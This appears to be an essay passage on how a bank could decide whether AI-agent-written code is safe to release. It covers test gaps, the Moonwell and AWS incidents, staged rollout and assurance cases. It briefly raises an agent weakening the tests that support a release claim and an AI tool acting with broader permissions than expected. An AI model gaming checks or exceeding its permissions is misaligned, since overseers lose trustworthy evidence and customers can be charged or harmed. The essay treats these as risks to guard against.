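| Conformance | The specification and the program | The specification ties keys to the user, but the code ties them to the session | Yes, as far as the tests or proofs reach |
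| Evaluation | The tests the agent can see and the specification | Every visible test logs in once | Yes, if someone else writes further tests and keeps them from the agent |
| Model | The assumed environment and production | The app creates a new key after a restart | No, the bank also has to learn from real operation |

More and better tests narrow the conformance and evaluation gaps but don't fully close them, because hidden tests also sample only some of the possible inputs. More tests don't narrow the requirement gap if everyone derives the tests from the same incomplete specification.

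The Pong game in Goswami's study passed its 21 tests but narrowly missed a new requirement. Its value was 0.481 and the new minimum was 0.5, so the ball flew about one degree too steeply. The tests were still good evidence for the older requirements, but none of them checked the new one. After a repair raised the value to 0.500, the game needed one more piece of evidence alongside the old test results. Goswami took these figures from retained documentation and did not measure them again.

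### Two failures in production

Moonwell is a cryptocurrency lending service whose borrowers put up other tokens as collateral. In February 2026, a change to its price feeds made it value cbETH, a token worth more than $2,000, at just above $1. Cryptonewz (2026) reports that automated traders could repay about a dollar of a borrower's debt and take one cbETH in exchange. They seized about 1,096 cbETH, worth $2.44 million.

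The change had passed several checks. According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments, the commit passed human review, and 99.1% of Moonwell governance votes were in favour. Comparing the new price with the market price before activating the change would have exposed an error this large.

There is good evidence that the change caused the losses. Moonwell's recovery plan, as MEXC summarises it, attributes them to the service's behaviour under this proposal, not to user error. The role of AI is less certain. The commit message named Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author, and Rekt credits Claude with contributions such as a fix to number validation. This shows that Claude worked on the change, but not who introduced the wrong price or whether a person working alone would have avoided it.

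The cause of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services is disputed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* relays a Financial Times report that the company's AI tools caused it. Amazon replied that its coding tool, Kiro, asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the employee using it had "broader permissions than expected". GeekWire adds that Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, said the disruption affected one service in one region, and argued that any developer tool could have caused it.

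These accounts are partly compatible, because an agent may have taken a harmful action that the wrong permissions allowed. Amazon sells Kiro and so has an interest in blaming the permissions, while the Financial Times relied partly on employees' accounts. An outsider would need the session record to judge how much the agent contributed. Either way, the bank should check the permissions its agent has as well as the product's default settings.

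AI can also contribute to an outage without changing any code, and tests of AI-written changes would not cover that. After a series of outages on its shopping site in early 2026, Amazon denied reports that AI-written code was responsible. It said that in one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

Surveys can't establish how common such failures are. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders linked an incident in the previous six months to AI coding tools. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software, and relied on the leaders' own judgement of the cause. Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 IT professionals also associated AI use with faster delivery and less stable software. But Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva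 minute, dar poate crea probleme* notes that the researchers didn't show that AI-generated code directly causes more failures. Part of the problem may be that firms are making more changes.

### Staged release, monitoring and rollback

In a staged release, the bank gives the change to a small share of customers first and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. The bank monitors each stage and can roll back to the previous version. This can expose false assumptions about production while few customers are affected.

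A small first stage can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose the bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are retries and 20 are retries after a new login (these numbers are invented). With the session-key fault, a full release would cause about 20 double charges a day. A release to 1% of customers would cause one every five days on average, so there is about an 82% chance of seeing none on the first day and about a 6% chance of seeing none in two weeks. The bank should therefore end each stage after a set number of relevant retries rather than a set number of days.

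Even a long trial can miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a faulty fix that Microsoft installed in July 2026 on the servers in front of Microsoft 365. The fix ran worldwide for more than three months before a certain kind of load made the servers stop responding. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, as IBTimes UK's *Senior Engineer Cites Reported 15-Hour Microsoft Outage* also reports. A staged release would have caught the fault only if that load had occurred during one of the stages.

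Monitoring is useful only if someone can act on it quickly. Moonwell detected the wrong price within about four minutes and reduced its lending limits, but correcting the price required a vote and a five-day waiting period. Meanwhile, the traders kept seizing collateral. The bank should decide in advance that one confirmed double charge stops the release and give the engineer on duty the authority to switch off retries without a meeting.

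Rollback needs testing too. The bank's old payment service has no protection against repeated requests. If the bank restores it while customers' phones still run the new app, the app will keep retrying and the old service will debit every attempt. The bank therefore needs a way to turn off retries in the app before it restores the old service. Playtech notes that going back to an earlier version can cause further problems if the update also changed a database.

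Some harm remains after a successful rollback. The bank can refund 50 euros, but the missing money may already have caused the customer's rent payment to fail. It can't recall personal data that an agent has sent to an outside server. Even purely financial harm can be slow to repair. At Moonwell, about 181 borrowers lost roughly $2.68 million, and the recovery plan offered about $310,000 immediately and the rest over 12 months. A wrong dose from an insulin pump could injure a patient before anyone noticed. A firm therefore needs more evidence before the first stage when the possible harm is harder to reverse.

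When an assumption proves wrong in production, Sion and April would turn the incident into a new guarantee or open question for the next release. For example, if a customer's phone restarts and creates a new key, the bank should refund her and also add that case to its requirements.

### Deciding what to demonstrate before coding starts

Sion and April propose a verification contract, which states what the team must demonstrate before release. An agent may draft the contract, but a person approves it before the agent writes any code. This is meant to prevent the team, once it has finished a change, from giving in to the temptation to treat whatever evidence it has as sufficient. The contract lists guarantees that could turn out to be false, the evidence each one needs, and questions that the specification leaves open.

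Their example is a service in which users may read only their own documents. One guarantee is that no request by one user returns another's document, whether through search, a list or an export. The required evidence includes tests over generated sequences of requests, and tests that detect every mutant (a deliberately altered version) of the code that checks access. The open question is whether an administrator may read everything. None of the AI verifiers in their experiment raised that question, so the bank can't count on a model to find all the gaps in a specification.

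For the retry feature, the contract could contain three guarantees:

1. For any user and key, the service debits the account at most once, however often the user logs in between attempts.
2. This remains true when two attempts reach different servers at the same moment.
3. A payment with a new key and enough money in the account goes through.

Without the third guarantee, a service that refused every payment would satisfy the contract. The bank could require generated sequences that include new logins, a test on several servers, and tests that kill every mutant of the code that looks up keys. It might still be unclear how long the service has to keep a key. If the app stops retrying after one day, keeping keys for 30 days leaves a wide margin.

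The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than the amount of code, so a person can still read it when the change runs to thousands of lines. But a badly chosen contract will lead to convincing evidence for the wrong guarantees.

After the checks, the team issues an assurance report that marks each requirement as verified, partly verified, violated or not verified. In Sion and April's example, a payment change is blocked because retrying a timed-out request created two transactions. The report also lists simultaneous retries across several servers as "not verified", because the test environment didn't have multiple servers. Reporting only that 98% of tests passed would hide both facts. Sion and April give no overall trust score, because nobody has an empirical basis for combining such different kinds of evidence into one number.

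These contracts and reports are still a proposal. The experiment gave its verifiers an ordinary specification and produced neither document.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

An assurance case links the results to the decision they are meant to support. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, describe it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. Firms in safety-critical industries have used such cases for more than fifty years. For the retry feature, the parts are:

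- Claim: the service debits each user at most once per key.
- Evidence: 10,000 generated sequences of logins and retries produced no second debit.
- Argument: the sequences cover the ways in which a retry can reach the service, so a fault would probably have shown up.
- Assumption: the app sends the same key with every attempt.
- Defeater, a stated reason for doubt: all the sequences ran on one server, while production uses several.

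This is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that the claim is false. A record of two debits for one key would be a rebutting defeater, because it would contradict the claim. The bank can answer an undercutting defeater with better evidence, but if it confirms a second debit, it has to change the software or the claim.

### Evidence that works only in combination

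Some claims need several pieces of evidence at once. In Goswami's IronBlocks example, a system must stop invalid actions from taking effect. Showing this requires evidence both that the system recognises invalid actions and that its decisions are always enforced. A system that recognises an invalid action might still carry it out, and one whose decisions are always enforced might wrongly decide that the action is valid.

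Goswami tested a simplified evidence-selection method that ignores such dependencies. It treated each joint premise as sufficient by itself, so it would accept either half of the IronBlocks evidence alone. In 135 of 267 evaluations, it selected evidence that didn't support everything it was supposed to support.

The result shows that every item on a checklist can pass while the argument behind it is invalid. The failure rate, just over half, is not an estimate of how often real teams make this mistake, because Goswami generated the benchmark's evidence networks artificially and supplied the rules for combining evidence. The simplified method failed in all 135 evaluations from the families of networks with required joint premises and in none of the other 132, so the overall rate depends on how many networks of each type the benchmark contained.

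A Rust program in the same study is closer to the bank's problem. It passed its tests of single steps but failed its tests of sequences of steps, and the session-key fault also appears only in a sequence. No rule allowed the single-step results to replace the sequence results, so Goswami's method reported that no selection of the available evidence was sufficient.

### A release case for the retry feature

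Suppose the bank wants to release version 4.2 of its payment service. The case for release rests on three claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The service debits each user at most once per key | Generated sequences with new logins, a two-login test written by a person, and tests that kill every mutant of the key lookup | The app reuses the key for every attempt |
| The agent stayed within its permissions, and a person approved the change | The session log, a matching network log, branch-protection records, and an approval from an account the agent can't use | All of the agent's network traffic passes through the recorded gateway |
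| The package for release comes from the commit that the bank tested and reviewed | Signed test and build records with matching digests, and an independent rebuild | No attacker has corrupted both builds |

The bank needs all three claims. Without the identity claim, the test results might be from a different package. Without the conduct claim, the agent could have weakened the tests that support the double-charging claim. Even if the package is traceable and the agent followed its rules, the software may still charge customers twice.

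The agent's benchmark score doesn't appear in the table, because it describes the tool and not this change.

The assurance report for the first attempt marks the contract's second guarantee as not verified because all the tests ran on one server. Two servers might still debit the same account at once, and this defeater blocks the release.

In response, the engineers store the user, the key and the debit in a single database record, and set the database to refuse a second record with the same user and key. Using one record also prevents a crash from saving the key without the debit, or the debit without the key. The engineers then send 50,000 pairs of simultaneous attempts to four test servers, and each pair produces exactly one debit. To confirm that the test can detect the fault, they remove the database rule from a copy of the system, and the test fails.

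The repair changed the code, so the earlier signatures and approvals refer to a different commit, and the bank can't attach the new result to the old case. It has to rerun the full suite, review the new lines, check the record of any new agent session and build the package again.

One risk remains if the main database fails, because the backup that takes over may lack the last second of records. If a payment from that second had already left the bank, the retry would find no record of it and send the money again. At a million payments a day, the bank handles about 12 a second, so with two such failures a year, up to about 24 payments could be sent twice. The bank could remove this risk by waiting for the backup to confirm every payment, but that would slow all of them down.

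In this invented example, Ines Moreau, the head of payment operations, has the authority to accept the risk or hold the release. She accepts the risk for six months on three conditions. Her team must compare the bank's debits with the payment network's records after every switch to the backup, refund any duplicate the same day, and test a switch under realistic load before the six months end. The claim must also change to "at most one debit per user and key, except for payments in the last second before a database failure", because the original wording would hide the exception from the next person who relied on it.

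The bank's rule was that a retry must never cause a second charge, so this is an exception to a firm requirement. If Moreau didn't have the authority to grant it, version 4.2 would have to wait for a repair.

Before the release, the engineer on duty rehearses switching off retries and restoring the old service. The release then starts with 1% of customers and stops at the first confirmed double charge.

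### A change that needs much less

Sion and April would ask for more evidence when a change carries more risk. A change to access control might need tests that kill every mutant of the access checks, while a few ordinary examples could be enough for a formatting tool.

Suppose the agent corrects a spelling mistake on the bank's help page. The bank could accept an automated check that only that page's text has changed, a person's quick look at the page, and the signed build record it already creates for every release. Nobody needs to plant faults, reconstruct the agent's whole session or sign for a residual risk. If the page looks wrong, the bank can restore the old text, and the mistake will probably have done little harm.

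The bank shouldn't let the agent decide which changes are low-risk. A rule based on the files a change touches is a good start, but it can miss how the change affects customers. Suppose a new sentence on the help page tells customers to start a new payment whenever one times out. The app would create a new key for the new payment, and customers who followed the advice could pay twice even though the payment code hadn't changed. A person who knows payments should read any text that tells customers what to do with their money.

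### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Critics of assurance cases worry that a team told to argue for release will look for favourable evidence and stop when it has enough. A British inquiry found something like this in 2009, when it reported on an RAF Nimrod that caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but it missed the key dangers, and many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway". This is strong evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but one disaster can't show how often cases fail or whether another method would have done better.

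A safety case can also be so long that it hinders the review it is meant to support. Yu and colleagues cite an air-traffic system whose safety case may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may check the presentation instead of the reasoning. They also usually know less about the system than the people who wrote the case.

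Defenders can reply that a release decision involves an argument whether or not anyone writes it down, and that a written argument is easier to attack. At the bank, the defeater about several servers would have been easy to overlook if the approval had said only "all tests passed". Settling the contract before coding also makes it harder for the team to adjust the claims to fit the results.

These replies work only if someone has a reason to look for doubts. The bank could ask an engineer from another team to argue against the release, and require the case to include every defeater that engineer raised and how the team resolved it. That helps with confirmation bias, but a team under pressure could still record a few easy doubts and leave out the difficult one. The best remedy for the paperwork problem is probably to keep the case to a page or two, link to the evidence, and use the full procedure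 only for changes that could do serious harm.

AI can do some of the reviewing. Yu and colleagues had four models review assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. Most of the models performed fairly well, but they sometimes invented problems or gave comments too general to use. The researchers concluded that people still needed to refine the reviews. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old, so current models may well do better.

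Experimental evidence on the main question is scarce. Sion and April say that a user study is still needed to find out whether assurance reports lead to better release decisions than ordinary test results do. Goswami warns that people may instead treat a complete set of evidence as a guarantee of correctness, even when a requirement is missing or a rule is wrong.

A bank could run a small version of that study. It could take past changes, some with faults that appeared only after release, and give one group of reviewers the ordinary test results and another the full release case. If the second group approved just as many faulty changes, the extra documents would not be worth producing. The bank should also count how many sound changes each group blocked, because a group could approve fewer faulty changes simply by rejecting more changes overall.
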